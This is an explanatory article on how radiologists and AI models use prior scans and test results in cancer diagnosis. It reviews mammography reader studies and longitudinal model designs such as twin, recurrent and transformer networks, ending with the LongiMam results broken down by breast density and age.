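# Earlier Scans and Test Results in AI Cancer Diagnosis: When Comparison Over Time Helps and When It Causes Errors

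## What does an earlier scan tell a reader that the current one does not?

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, usually compare a scan with an older one, if it exists, when checking for cancer. They look for anything that has appeared, grown or stayed the same. Many artificial intelligence (AI) models for cancer use only one examination at a time, but developers increasingly build models that compare examinations over time. Such models exist for mammograms (breast X-rays), CT scans of the lungs, MRI scans of the prostate, blood tests and medical records.

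The current exam is the scan or test that a doctor or a model is interpreting now. A prior is an earlier scan, report or test result from the same patient, used for comparison. Any difference between the two is an interval change, whether it comes from a growing tumour or from a breast lying at a slightly different angle in the machine. An interval change that does not come from disease is a spurious change. A single-exam model uses only the current exam, while a longitudinal model also uses one or more priors.

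Much of the research on human readers concerns mammography, where earlier scans are common. *Expanding Horizons* (Retson and Eghtedari, 2023) cites a study in which more than 90% of examinations had a comparison film. AI developers also use this research. For example, *Temporal Machine Learning Analysis of Prior Mammograms for Breast Cancer Risk Prediction* (Li, Robinson and colleagues, 2023) gives radiologists' better results with earlier scans as a reason to expect that a computer would benefit from them too.

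### What readers use a prior for

A prior can help with four different jobs, and a good result in one of them does not guarantee a good result in another.

- Detection means deciding whether cancer is present now. In screening, where the people examined have no symptoms, almost everyone is healthy and the reader has to find the few who are not.
- Judging a known lesion starts later. The reader has already found something, and wants to know whether it is benign or malignant. Growth since the last scan counts against it.
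- Risk prediction means estimating the chance that doctors will diagnose cancer within a stated number of years. The images may show no abnormality at all.
- In follow-up of treatment, the prior is the baseline. The doctor measures whether a known tumour has shrunk, stayed stable or grown since therapy began.

### Measures of accuracy

Sensitivity is the share of people with cancer whom a reader flags. Specificity is the share of people without cancer whom the reader does not flag. The recall rate is the share of all screened people whom the clinic calls back for more tests. Suppose 1,000 women attend screening and 6 of them have cancer. A reader who recalls 5 of the 6, along with 70 healthy women, has a sensitivity of 83%, a specificity of 93% and a recall rate of 7.5%. Nearly all the recalls are false alarms. Because so few of the women have cancer, a small change in specificity affects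 far more of them than a small change in sensitivity.

The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a reader or model scores a random cancer case above a random cancer-free case; 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Unlike sensitivity and specificity, the AUC does not depend on how suspicious a finding must look before the reader acts on it. If a reader only becomes more reluctant to recall women, specificity rises and sensitivity falls, but the AUC does not change.

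Li and colleagues' study is a small, early example of risk prediction scored in this way. It used mammograms of 99 women from the years before anyone had noticed an abnormality. Biopsies later found cancer in 49 of the women and a benign lesion in 50. Models that used several past mammograms reached an AUC of 0.63 or 0.65, depending on the type of image features, while models that used only one reached 0.52 or 0.54, close to guessing. The two groups of models also used different learning methods, so the gap is not due only to the extra images.

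### How a comparison changes the odds

An earlier scan can be informative even when the current one is perfectly clear. In an invented example, a radiologist finds a small dense spot on a mammogram, and 5% of such spots are cancer. Out of 1,000 such spots, 50 are cancers and 950 are benign. Suppose that, compared with the earlier mammogram, 80% of the cancers look new but only 20% of the benign spots do.

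The findings that look new include 40 cancers and 190 benign spots, so the chance of cancer is 40 in 230, or about 17%. Those that look unchanged include 10 cancers and 760 benign spots, so the chance is 10 in 770, or about 1.3%. Based on the current exam alone, every one of these patients had a 5% chance of cancer. Comparing it with the earlier scan separates a group that needs more tests from a much larger group that mostly does not.

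The same sum is quicker in odds. The starting odds of cancer are 1 to 19. To update them, multiply by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often cancers look new than benign findings do:

odds after "new" = (1/19) × (80% / 20%) = 4/19, or about 17%

The value of the comparison therefore depends on that ratio. If women stand differently at the second visit and 40% of benign findings look new as a result, the ratio drops from 4 to 2. The new-looking findings then include 380 benign spots and 40 cancers, so looking new raises the chance of cancer only to 40 in 420, about 9.5%. If 80% of benign findings looked new, the ratio would be 1, and looking new would not change the chance of cancer.

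Spurious change weakens the reassurance from an unchanged finding much less than it weakens the warning from a new one. Even if 40% of benign findings look new, an unchanged finding has only a 1.7% chance of being cancer. Cancers that grow too slowly to look different weaken the reassurance more. If only half of the cancers looked new, and benign findings looked new at the rate first assumed, an unchanged finding would have a 3.2% chance of being cancer.

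Even in the favourable version, a radiologist who recalls only the findings that look new spares 760 people an unnecessary recall but misses 10 of the 50 cancers.

### Records from ordinary screening

Yankaskas and colleagues (2011) made the largest comparison of radiologists reading with and without earlier mammograms, using more than a million screening mammograms from community practice in the United States. Akwo, Trieu and Lewis (2023) give the results in *Does the availability of prior mammograms improve radiologists’ observer performance?*, a review of 15 studies. The recall rate was 6.9% with earlier mammograms and 14.9% without them, and specificity was 93.5% with them and 85.7% without. But sensitivity was lower with earlier mammograms, at 78.9% compared with 87.4%, and radiologists found fewer cancers, 3.7 per 1,000 compared with 7.1.

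These figures alone do not show that priors halve recalls or make radiologists miss cancers, because the women with priors differ from those without. Women with priors are mostly regular attenders, while many of the others are being screened for the first time. A first screen can pick up any cancer that has built up over the years, whereas a later screen mainly finds what has become visible since the last one. Cancers at a first screen may also be larger and easier to see, which would raise sensitivity even if radiologists read the scans no better.

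The size of this difference shows in programmes that report first and later visits separately. In Taiwan, *The Effects of Prior Mammography Screening* (2022) gives 7.4 cancers per 1,000 women at first visits and 4.9 at follow-up visits, with recall rates of 9.7% and 4.2%. In the Australian state of New South Wales, according to *The impact of the BreastScreen NSW transition from film to digital mammography* (2025), radiologists reading digital images recalled 130 of every 1,000 women at first screens and 48.6 at later ones. Some of that gap is presumably the work of the priors, and some of it is a difference between the women. Totals like these cannot separate the two. (A model trained on such records could pick up the same confusion, since the mere existence of a prior is a clue to how regularly someone attends.)

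Age also complicates the comparison, because radiologists tend to recall younger women more often. *Improving Screening Mammography Outcomes Through Comparison With Multiple Prior Mammograms* (Hayward, Ray and colleagues, 2016) covers 46,288 consecutive screening exams of 22,792 women at one American centre. Radiologists recalled 16.6% of the women with no prior, 7.8% of those with one and 6.3% of those with two or more. The women with no prior were 49.5 years old on average, and those with two or more were 61.5. Adjusting for age changed the result only slightly, moving the odds of recall with one prior from 0.43 to 0.47 times the odds with none. The adjustment could not remove the difference between first-time and returning attenders, so Hayward and colleagues did not compare cancer detection with the group that had no priors.

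In *Differential value of comparison with previous examinations in diagnostic versus screening mammography*, Burnside, Sickles and colleagues (2002) restricted their analysis to 48,281 exams of women who had all had mammography before. They compared results by whether the radiologist had looked at the old images alongside the new ones. In the 38,456 screening exams, the recall rate was 4.9% without comparison and 3.8% with it. Cancer detection was similar, at 5.5 per 1,000 without comparison and 5.2 with it.

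That is a reduction of about a fifth, whereas Yankaskas and colleagues' figures imply more than half. The contrast is not exact, because the two studies differ in place and period and radiologists at Burnside's centre already recalled few women. Still, it suggests that a good part of the large effect in mixed populations comes from differences among the women themselves. Burnside and colleagues also found that cancers in screening exams compared with earlier ones were at an earlier stage and had spread less often to the armpit lymph nodes, a benefit that a count of cancers does not capture.

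The other 9,825 exams were diagnostic, done to investigate a symptom or abnormality, and here the pattern was reversed. Radiologists recommended biopsy in 9.4% of exams with comparison and 4.3% without, and found 39 cancers per 1,000 exams with comparison and 11 without. Radiologists may try harder to obtain old films when a case already worries them, which is at least as likely to explain the higher detection rate as the comparison itself. We can't tell from these data which explanation is right, because the comparisons weren't assigned at random.

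### Reader studies

A reader study avoids most of these difficulties. Radiologists interpret the same cases twice, once with the earlier scans and once without, waiting weeks or months between readings so that they forget the images. The women, the cancers and the readers are then the same in both conditions.

In *Access to prior screening mammograms affects the specificity but not sensitivity* (Akwo, Trieu and colleagues, 2024), eight readers interpreted 72 digital mammograms with and without prior mammograms, six months apart. Diagnostic Imaging's *How Does Access to Previous Mammography Exams Impact Current Mammography Interpretation* reports that specificity was 91.1% with priors and 76.3% without. Sensitivity was 67.5% with priors and 71.3% without, a difference well within chance. Readers were 62% less likely to raise a false alarm when they had the priors. Their relative risk of missing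 a cancer with priors was 1.14 (95% confidence interval 0.88 to 1.49), so the study is too small to exclude a considerable rise in missed cancers. All eight read with priors first, so any change in their reading habits over the six months would be mixed up with the effect of the priors.

Older studies mostly support the same conclusion. The table compares that study with four others, by Thurfjell and colleagues (2000), Sumkin and colleagues (2003), Soh and colleagues (2014) and Kim and colleagues (2017). The cancer counts for Thurfjell and colleagues are from *A Review of Computer-Aided Breast Cancer Diagnosis Using Sequential Mammograms* (2022), and the other older figures are from the 2023 review.

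| Study | Readers and cases | Sensitivity without → with priors | Specificity without → with priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thurfjell and colleagues | 3 readers, 150 cases | 40 → 37 cancers found | 87% → 96% |
| Sumkin and colleagues | 12 readers, 128 cases | 73% → 71% | 63% → 72% |
| Soh and colleagues | 10 readers, 200 cases | 76% → 80% | 87% → 91% |
| Kim and colleagues | 3 readers, 116 cases | 69.4% → 69.4% | 85.9% → 93.8% |
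| Akwo and colleagues | 8 readers, 72 cases | 71.3% → 67.5% | 76.3% → 91.1% |

Specificity rises in every row, although Soh and colleagues judged the differences in their own study too small to count as an effect. Sensitivity falls slightly in three rows, rises in one and stays the same in the other. None of the percentages applies directly to a clinic, because reader studies include a higher proportion of cancers than clinics see, the readers know this, and their errors harm no patients.

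Four of the five studies in the review that measured AUC found no difference between reading with and without priors. Kim and colleagues, for example, found an AUC of 0.82 without priors and 0.81 with them. These results suggest that priors raise readers' threshold for recalling patients without making them better at telling cancer from normal tissue. If so, a clinic could get the same result by telling its radiologists to be less cautious.

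But an ordinary AUC gives full credit to a reader who suspects the right woman because of the wrong spot. Studies that also check the location have results more favourable to priors. In *Importance of comparison of current and prior mammograms in breast cancer screening* (Roelofs, Karssemeijer and colleagues, 2007), twelve experienced radiologists marked suspicious places on 160 mammograms. Half came from women later diagnosed with breast cancer, and all the cancers were visible in retrospect. At an equal rate of correctly located cancers, the readers marked 44% fewer harmless places when they had the priors. A shift of threshold cannot produce that difference, so the priors improved discrimination, which a clinic could in principle use to reduce false alarms or find more cancers.

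The newer evidence on this point is mixed. The eight readers in the 2024 study showed no significant gain on a location-based score. *Impact of prior mammograms on observer performance in screening mammography* (2025), Akwo's doctoral thesis, reports that 13 radiographers, the staff who take the images, improved on both the location-based score and the AUC, again with no change in sensitivity. Most likely, priors modestly improve discrimination, and nearly all of the benefit is fewer recalls.

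An earlier mammogram may help radiologists avoid recalling healthy women. *Investigating the effect of adding comparisons with prior mammograms* (Timberg, Hellgren and colleagues, 2025) tested five radiologists on 200 cases of digital breast tomosynthesis, an X-ray technique that builds a nearly three-dimensional image. Each radiologist read every case twice, once from the tomosynthesis alone and once with an ordinary mammogram from about 22 months earlier. With the earlier mammogram, the average recall rate dropped from 26% to 9% among 50 healthy women whom the original trial had not recalled, and from 60% to 33% among 80 women whom the trial had recalled needlessly on tomosynthesis alone.

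Recalls of women with cancer fell too, from an average of 69% to 53% across the 30 cancers in the set, and the number of cancers that all five radiologists recalled fell from 14 to 8. The drop was statistically significant in only one of the three subgroups of ten cancers. The second reading also included a flat image computed from the current tomosynthesis, so the prior was not the only difference between the readings. The proposed mechanism is still plausible. Tomosynthesis shows some cancers that a flat mammogram cannot, and a radiologist who compares such a cancer with a flat prior may miss a change.

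*The Impact of Prior Mammograms on the Diagnostic Performance of Radiologists* (Trieu, Borecky and colleagues, 2023), the study with the most participants, analysed the test results of 612 Australian radiologists on 540 mammograms. Sensitivity was 80.3% for cases without priors, 78.5% for cases with a prior from another manufacturer's machine, and 71.2% for cases with a prior from the same manufacturer. One explanation Trieu and colleagues offer is that a reader who sees a normal earlier scan tends to repeat the earlier verdict. This study is the easiest to misread because the three groups contained different cases, not the same cases with and without priors, and every case without a prior came from a first screening. The groups contained 63, 47 and 69 cancers. Testing more radiologists makes the scores for those cancers more precise, but doesn't show that the three groups were equally hard.

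Trieu and colleagues suggest that radiologists form an impression from the current images before they open a prior from the same manufacturer. Roelofs and colleagues tested a different approach, in which radiologists open the prior only in doubtful cases. Their readers said they needed the prior in 24% to 33% of cases, and performance improved less when priors were available only on request than when they were always available. One reason is that radiologists had difficulty picking out the cases in which a prior would help them, according to *The Impact of Prior Mammograms in Mammography Screening* (Roelofs, Wedekind and colleagues, 2004), an earlier report on ten readers.

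### When the reader notices a change

Although false alarms fall overall, Yankaskas and colleagues found, according to Retson and Eghtedari, that they became more frequent when a comparison mammogram was available and the radiologist noted an apparent change. The two results are consistent because most healthy women's scans look much the same from one visit to the next, which reassures the radiologist. A smaller number look different because of how the woman stood or because of normal changes in her body, and comparison with an earlier scan can then make an unremarkable scan seem worrying.

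Some cancers show only as a change from earlier scans, so radiologists cannot simply discount change. Hayward and colleagues describe one example, a developing asymmetry, which is an area of denser tissue in one breast that is new or growing. One of their patients, a 75-year-old woman, had a developing asymmetry that was an invasive cancer. Another, aged 59, had an asymmetry that looked the same across several earlier mammograms, and the radiologist did not recall her.

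Their remedy is to look at more than one prior. Normal breast tissue looks different from year to year as positioning and technique vary, so a radiologist with several earlier exams is more likely to find one taken in nearly the same position. A longer series also makes slow growth easier to recognise. This is consistent with the results at their centre, where the odds of recall, adjusted for age, were 14% lower with two or more priors than with one. The share of recalled women who had cancer rose from 5.6% to 10.5%, and the number of cancers found rose from 4.3 to 6.6 per 1,000 exams.

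The rise in cancers is the less certain of these findings. It barely reached statistical significance, and the women with several priors were six years older on average, which Hayward and colleagues estimate would account for about 1 of the 2.3 additional cancers per 1,000. More of them had also had breast cancer before (8.2% against 4.5%). Their most recent prior was also more recent, with a median age of 14 months against 26, and in Sumkin and colleagues' reader study, readers had better specificity with a one-year-old mammogram for comparison than with a two-year-old one. Some of the effect that Hayward and colleagues attribute to the number of priors may therefore be due to how recent the last one was.

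## How does an AI model compare two examinations?

An AI model receives a scan as a grid of numbers that give the brightness of each point. To compare two exams, the model must combine two of these grids, and designs differ mainly in when they do this. Some models subtract one image from the other at the start. Most first condense each exam into a much shorter list of numbers, called features, and then compare the lists. Others follow a single lesion from scan to scan, or score each exam separately and compare only the scores. Early comparison preserves fine detail but makes a model more sensitive to differences in the patient's position and the machine used.

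An invented mammogram with only four patches illustrates the trade-off. The patches' brightness values are (2, 2, 8, 2). A year earlier they were (2, 2, 4, 2), so the spot in the third patch has become brighter.

### Subtracting one image from the other

The inputs are the current image and a prior that software has already aligned with it. Alignment means computing which point in the prior corresponds to which point in the current exam. The model then subtracts the brightness values point by point and searches the result for suspicious areas:

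(2, 2, 8, 2) − (2, 2, 4, 2) = (0, 0, 4, 0)

Everything that stayed the same cancels out, and the growing spot remains at its location. Now suppose the breast lay one patch further to the right a year ago and the software failed to correct for it. The prior becomes (2, 2, 2, 4), and the difference becomes (0, 0, 6, −2). An old spot that has grown looks like a new spot beside one that has vanished.

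Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TALON*, consider direct subtraction of image patches unreliable for this reason. More recent models therefore tend to subtract features instead of raw brightness. *The Impact of Longitudinal Mammogram Alignment on Breast Cancer Risk Assessment* (2025) describes a network that aligns the prior, computes a difference that accounts for the elapsed time, and passes on separate lists of features for the aligned prior, the difference and the current image. Keeping all three matters because a difference alone does not show whether the tissue around a change looks normal. *Longitudinal Multi-View Modeling for Breast Cancer Risk Prediction* (2026) extends alignment to both standard mammographic views, from above and at an angle. Earlier models either aligned a single view or used several views without aligning them.

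### Twin networks

A twin network, also known as a Siamese network, runs the same encoder on both exams. The encoder turns each image into a list of numbers called features. Because the same encoder produces both lists, the model can compare them number by number.

Suppose the encoder in the example computes just two features, the average and highest brightness. The current exam becomes (3.5, 8), the prior becomes (2.5, 4), and the difference is (1, 4). The shifted prior also becomes (2.5, 4), so the shift that spoiled the subtraction does not change the difference here.

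However, these features do not record where a spot is. If the earlier mammogram had been (8, 2, 2, 2), one spot would have faded and another would have appeared two patches away, but both exams would still give (3.5, 8), and the difference would be (0, 0). Real encoders lose much less information because they compute hundreds of features, and many keep a coarse grid of them for different parts of the image. But a later comparison cannot recover any detail that the encoder discards.

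The way a model combines the two lists also matters. *Enhancing Breast Cancer Risk Prediction by Incorporating Prior Images* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested a simple model, PRIME, that adds the features of the two exams together. In the example the sum is (6, 12), and it would be the same if the spot had faded from 8 to 4, because a plain sum does not record which exam came first.

### Recurrent networks

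A recurrent network reads the exams in order, oldest first, and carries a list of numbers from one exam to the next as a memory. At each exam, learned settings called gates determine how much of the memory to keep and how much of the new exam to add. After the last exam, a final layer turns the memory into a risk estimate. The order of the exams affects the result, and the network can respond to a trend over many visits, such as a slow, steady rise in density.

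LRP-NET, which Dadsetan and colleagues published in 2022, uses an image network to condense each mammogram and a gated recurrent unit, a common type of recurrent network, to process the results in sequence, according to *A new Time-decay Radiomics Integrated Network (TRINet)* (Yeoh, Strand and colleagues, 2024). It performed best with four earlier exams. The dataset was small for learning such sequences, with 200 women according to *The LongiMam model for improved breast cancer risk prediction using longitudinal mammograms* (2025).

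Zhou, Arefan and colleagues (2025) object in *Δt-Mamba3D* that models of this kind condense each exam into a single list of features before comparing them, and so lose the fine detail of a lesion's shape and growth. Their model keeps an 8-by-8 grid of features for each exam and processes up to eight exams with a state-space model, a newer relative of the recurrent network. It can therefore relate a region of the breast to the same region at earlier visits, although each grid cell still covers a sizeable piece of tissue.

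### Transformers

A transformer uses attention, a calculation that takes information directly from any earlier exam, so the model doesn't have to carry that information forward through every later one. The model computes a query from the current exam, and a key and a value from each earlier exam. The better a key matches the query, the higher that earlier exam's score. A function called softmax converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the model takes the weighted average of the values.

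PRIME+, the full version of Lee and colleagues' model, uses attention to compare the current mammogram with one earlier mammogram of the same view. The same encoder processes both images. The current image's features form the query and the earlier image's features form the keys and values, so each part of the current image can draw on whichever parts of the earlier one resemble it, without a separate alignment step. The model then joins the result to the current image's features and estimates the risk for each coming year.

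*Longitudinal Mammogram Risk Prediction*, by Karaman, Dodelzon and colleagues, introduced LoMaR, a model that compares whole visits. It condenses the four images from each visit into one list of numbers, and a transformer then combines the lists from the current visit and up to four earlier ones, a year apart. This allows a longer history than PRIME+ uses, but no direct comparison between places in the breast. LoMaR also uses the unchanged encoder from Mirai, a widely used model that predicts breast cancer risk from a single exam. Mirai's developers trained the encoder for that task, so it may discard details that matter only in a comparison.

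Attention can also depend on the age of the prior. In TRINet, Yeoh and colleagues multiply the queries and keys by a factor that shrinks as the prior gets older:

factor = e^(−A) × e^(−B × age)

A and B are fixed numbers, and "age" is the number of months since the prior divided by a maximum, with anything older counted as the maximum. To try this in the example, add a second prior from 36 months ago with the values (2, 2, 2, 2), whose features are (2, 2). Set A to 0, B to 1 and the maximum to 48 months, and suppose that both priors match the current exam equally well, with a score of 2. (The real model computes scores for many points in each image, not one score for each exam.)

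| | Prior from 12 months ago | Prior from 36 months ago |
|---|---|---|
| Features | (2.5, 4) | (2, 2) |
| Score before ageing | 2 | 2 |
| Factor | e^(−0.25) = 0.78 | e^(−0.75) = 0.47 |
| Score after ageing | 1.56 | 0.94 |
| Attention weight | 65% | 35% |

The weighted average of the two priors is (2.3, 3.3), and the current exam exceeds it by (1.2, 4.7). A prior's content can still outweigh its age, since the older prior would receive 58% of the weight if it had a score of 4.

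The formula moves scores towards zero, so it raises negative scores instead of lowering them. If both scores were −2, the older prior would receive the 65%. A model can learn to avoid such cases, but the formula does not prevent them.

It is unclear how much the exact weights matter. Sun and colleagues tested this in TALON, which drafts reports on chest X-rays and learns separate weights for signs of stability and signs of change. They scored the reports by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a report omits findings or invents them. The F1 was 0.525 with the learned weights, 0.523 with equal weights for all earlier examinations, and 0.524 with the learned weights shuffled among those examinations.

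### Following one lesion

Instead of comparing whole images, a model can compare a single lesion. A person or another program first marks the lesion on both scans. The simplest calculation then uses its volume on each date:

doubling time = days between scans × ln 2 ÷ ln(new volume ÷ old volume)

A round lung nodule that grows from 8 to 10 millimetres across has almost doubled in volume. Its doubling time is about 380 days if that growth took one year, and about 1,130 days if it took three.

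The nodule model from Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands uses a neural network to compare the scans. Its public page on Grand Challenge, *Deep learning to estimate pulmonary nodule malignancy risk*, lists the inputs as a current and a prior CT scan, the coordinates of the nodule on each, and the time between them. The output is a risk of malignancy between 0 and 1. Because the network takes in the images themselves, it can also use changes in a nodule's edge or density, which a doubling time leaves out. According to *Prior CT Improves Deep Learning for Malignancy Risk Estimation* (2023), the training scans were at most two years apart, so a longer gap would fall outside the model's training data.

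Marking the lesion on both scans removes most of the alignment problem. In Grand Challenge's example input, one nodule's coordinates differ by 83 millimetres along the body between two scans a year apart, which would ruin a direct subtraction of one scan from the other. But if someone marks a neighbouring nodule on the earlier scan by mistake, the model computes a change that never happened. A new nodule has no earlier coordinates, and this kind of model cannot respond to anything that appears elsewhere in the lung.

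### Following a score

A hospital can also run a single-exam model on each of a patient's exams and track how the score changes, which requires no new training and no alignment between exams. AuntMinnie's *Mirai shows changes over time for breast cancer prediction* (2025) covers a conference presentation by Constance Lehman of Massachusetts General Hospital, whose group tracked Mirai scores this way and found changes as early as four to five years before diagnosis.

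Each exam contributes only one number, so the series can show that a woman's risk score has risen but not what has changed in the breast. A new spot may go unnoticed if an old one fades at the same time and the score stays level. The series also does not show whether a suspicious-looking spot was already there five years ago, so the model cannot use that history to discount a harmless one. A reader can see at most that the score was high then too.

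### Giving old images or reports to a vision-language model

A vision-language model takes in images and text and answers in text. An encoder turns each image into a series of tokens, the same kind of unit the model uses for words. The model can then process the current images, the old images and the old report as one long sequence, using attention to relate them to one another. The old report may supply facts that no image contains, such as a biopsy result, but it also passes on the earlier radiologist's omissions and mistakes.

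A general-purpose model has no dedicated step for comparing images, and it can write a plausible sentence about change from the old report alone. TALON, by contrast, has a step that compares the current X-ray with up to five earlier ones, and it also uses the text of the most recent report. Sun and colleagues trained another version that kept the old report but left out the image comparison, and its F1 was only slightly lower, at 0.514 instead of 0.525.

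### Which designs are common

*Deep Learning for Longitudinal Medical Imaging* (Mussa, Tak and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 102 studies from 2018 to 2025. About 40% condensed each image and then analysed the sequence with a recurrent network or a transformer. Another 23% merged the features of all visits with a fixed operation that ignores their order, such as averaging or adding. Twin networks appeared mostly in smaller studies, often with fewer than 1,000 participants. Most of the studies (78%) used only two to four scans.

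Nearly half of the studies were about the brain, especially Alzheimer's disease, so the proportions for cancer may differ. The reviewers also excluded preprints and studies of large language models or models based on image alignment. When they rejected an article after reading it in full, the most common reason was that the model had learned from single exams and the researchers had only compared its outputs afterwards. Following a score over time is therefore probably much more common than the review's percentages indicate.

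### Why the model needs the dates

Two patients can have identical pairs of images, one pair taken a year apart and the other three years apart. In the example, the spot brightened by 4 in both patients, but three times as fast in the first. A model that receives only the images must give both patients the same answer. With real patients, it could tell the two intervals apart only through indirect clues, such as ageing tissue or a newer scanner.

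A model also needs the time between exams, not just their order. Zhou and colleagues point out that standard recurrent networks and transformers, including LoMaR, treat visits as evenly spaced. LoMaR's yearly positions probably reduce this problem in a programme with regular screening, but they do not distinguish a gap of 10 months from one of 14.

Developers have found several ways to include the time between examinations in a model. One of the older ones is *Distanced LSTM* (2019), a recurrent network for lung cancer tested on simulated images and on CT scans of more than 3,000 people.

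| Model | How elapsed time enters |
|---|---|
| Radboud nodule model | As a separate input, next to the two scans |
| LoMaR | As a fixed pattern of sine and cosine values for each position in the sequence |
| TRINet | As a factor that shrinks with the prior's age in months |
| TALON | As one of 13 learned codes, for bands from "same day" to "more than five years" |
| Distanced LSTM | Through the gates of the recurrent network |
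| Δt-Mamba3D | Through the rate at which the memory fades |
| PRIME+ | Not at all |

Lee and colleagues trained PRIME+ with a randomly chosen earlier examination, however old, but in use the model takes the most recent one. Random selection makes the model less dependent on a particular interval between examinations, but does not enable it to calculate a rate of growth.

In Δt-Mamba3D, the number of months since the last visit stretches each step of the calculation:

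step = s × (1 + γ × months ÷ 12)

Here s is a step size that the model computes from the image, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the time gap affects the step. A longer step makes the memory fade more. If s is 0.5, γ is 1 and the fading rate is 1, the model keeps e^(−1), or 37%, of its memory after a 12-month gap and e^(−2), or 14%, after 36 months.

Zhou and colleagues compared this model with an otherwise identical version that lacked the time gaps. They used the C-index, a measure like the AUC that also accounts for when doctors diagnosed the cancer. Including the time gaps raised the C-index from 0.713 to 0.742 on Swedish mammograms and from 0.716 to 0.738 on mammograms from another hospital. These gains are modest, and they may not come entirely from a better estimate of growth. Doctors ask some women to return sooner because something worries them, so a short gap can itself be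 a sign of higher risk. How the model uses the time gaps also matters. A variant that jumped back and forth between visits, applying the time gap at every jump, reached only 0.682 on the Swedish data, below the 0.701 of a basic version without time gaps.

### When there is no prior

Every screening programme has patients attending for the first time, and other patients have their old images at another hospital. A model that takes an earlier exam as input still needs something in its place. An image of zeros is a poor substitute because the difference in the subtraction example would be (2, 2, 8, 2), as if the whole breast were new. With a copy of the current exam, the difference would be (0, 0, 0, 0), and even a large cancer would look stable.

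When an earlier exam is missing, models usually fill its position with a blank and add a mask that removes the position from the calculation. A transformer then divides all of its attention among the available exams. LoMaR can run on an incomplete history, Δt-Mamba3D uses blanks and a mask, and TALON falls back on the current image's features when there are no earlier exams.

A mask prevents a false comparison, but it does not make a longitudinal model good at predicting from a single exam. In *Single-Exam Mammography Risk Prediction with Privileged History Distillation*, Karimian, Belharbi and colleagues (2026) trained LoMaR and a recurrent model, VMRA, on full histories, then hid the prior exams. As they hid more priors, predictions became less accurate, particularly for cancers four or five years ahead.

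Another option is a learned placeholder, a list of numbers adjusted during training to represent a missing earlier examination. This lets the model treat first-time attenders differently, but it may also learn the cancer rate among them in the training data, which can differ at other hospitals.

Karimian and colleagues go further and predict the missing features. During training, their model learns to estimate the features of earlier visits from the current exam and to imitate other models that have the full history. After training, it needs only the current exam. It predicted long-term risk better than longitudinal models run without the earlier exams, and recovered much of the accuracy those models had lost. But because the estimates come entirely from the current exam, two women with identical current mammograms receive the same estimated history, even if one has had her dense spot for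 ten years and the other's is new.

The remaining option is to use a separate single-exam model for people without priors. PRIME+ would need to be paired with one, since every exam in its dataset had at least one prior. The two models' scores may not be interchangeable, so a hospital should treat a 3% risk from one the same as a 3% risk from the other only if someone has checked both models against actual diagnoses.

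## Do earlier mammograms improve AI for breast cancer?

In a 2025 test on 2,673 women, earlier mammograms made almost no difference to AI that looks for a cancer already present. They seem to help more when a model predicts cancer years ahead. For that task, models that use several exams have beaten single-exam models by 0.01 to about 0.07 in AUC, though part of that lead comes from other differences between the models.

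### Why the task matters

When a model has to detect a cancer, the tumour is usually in the current image, but an earlier mammogram can still help, mainly by showing that a suspicious spot has been there for years. Other information, including gradual change in the breast, can add more when the model has to predict a cancer that doctors will diagnose in five years, because the current image may contain only faint signs of it.

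Sarah Hickman and colleagues tested how well AI could predict breast cancer from a single mammogram taken years before diagnosis. According to Hall (2026), in *Mammography Study*, they ran three commercial detection systems on 88,963 mammograms from 31,394 women. The systems reached AUCs of 0.72 to 0.76 one to two years before diagnosis, 0.67 to 0.70 three to four years before, and 0.60 to 0.64 five to six years before. At a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of cancer-free women, the systems flagged only 12.7% to 17% of future cancers ten years ahead, compared with the 10% that random scores would have flagged. Hickman and colleagues did not check whether the systems' scores were based on the area where the cancer later appeared.

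Detecting cancer and predicting risk overlap in practice, because studies of "risk" often include women whose cancer was already visible. For example, many developers test their models on CSAW-CC, a Swedish collection of mammograms. It contains 1,826 exams of women with cancer, 524 of them taken within 60 days of diagnosis (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025, *Predicting short- to long-term breast cancer risk from longitudinal mammographic screening history*). A model can score well on such exams by finding the existing tumour rather than predicting a future one.

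### Detection: the LongiMam test

The most informative experiment for this question is to score the same patients with and without their earlier mammograms, holding everything else fixed. Manel Rakez and colleagues came close to this in *The LongiMam model for improved breast cancer risk prediction using longitudinal mammograms*, published in September 2025. For each woman with cancer, the current exam was the one that showed the suspicious lesion and led to the biopsy, so the results that include this exam measure detection rather than future risk, despite the paper's title.

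The images came from two American screening centres and belonged to Therapixel, a French company that sells mammography AI and employs three of the researchers. The research team first trained LongiMam on single exams from a group of 131,297 women. They then selected the 26,760 women who had at least five screening visits, 678 of whom had cancer, and trained a separate version for each combination of exams. All the earlier exams were normal, and the typical gap between visits was about a year.

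LongiMam condenses each image into a list of 128 numbers, subtracts one breast's list from the other's, and passes the differences from successive visits to a recurrent network. The researchers tested every version on the same 2,673 women. If the cancer rate in this test group was the same as in the whole study group, about 68 of these women had cancer.

| Exams given to the model | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
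|---|---|---|
| Current exam only | 0.767 | 0.702–0.829 |
| Current exam and 1 prior | 0.768 | 0.704–0.831 |
| Current exam and 2 priors | 0.768 | 0.702–0.830 |
| Current exam and 3 priors | 0.770 | 0.709–0.834 |
| Current exam and 4 priors | 0.764 | 0.701–0.820 |
| 1 prior only | 0.644 | 0.572–0.714 |
| 2 priors only | 0.674 | 0.606–0.740 |
| 3 priors only | 0.664 | 0.594–0.732 |
| 4 priors only | 0.659 | 0.591–0.726 |

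The table does not support Rakez and colleagues' claim in the abstract that LongiMam "consistently improved prediction when prior mammograms were included". The largest gain in AUC is 0.003, and with four priors the AUC is 0.003 lower than with none. Each confidence interval extends about 0.06 either side of its estimate, twenty times the largest gain. A comparison on the same women is more precise than the separate intervals suggest, but these intervals do not show by how much. The researchers are more cautious in their discussion, where they describe the added benefit as modest.

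The results also differ between groups of women.

| Group in the test set | Current exam only | With 1 prior | With 2 | With 3 | With 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-dense breasts (1,496 women) | 0.822 | 0.803 | 0.811 | 0.796 | 0.820 |
| Dense breasts (1,177) | 0.706 | 0.717 | 0.714 | 0.723 | 0.707 |
| Under 55 (689) | 0.828 | 0.831 | 0.831 | 0.836 | 0.813 |
| 55 and over (1,984) | 0.748 | 0.748 | 0.747 | 0.749 | 0.747 |

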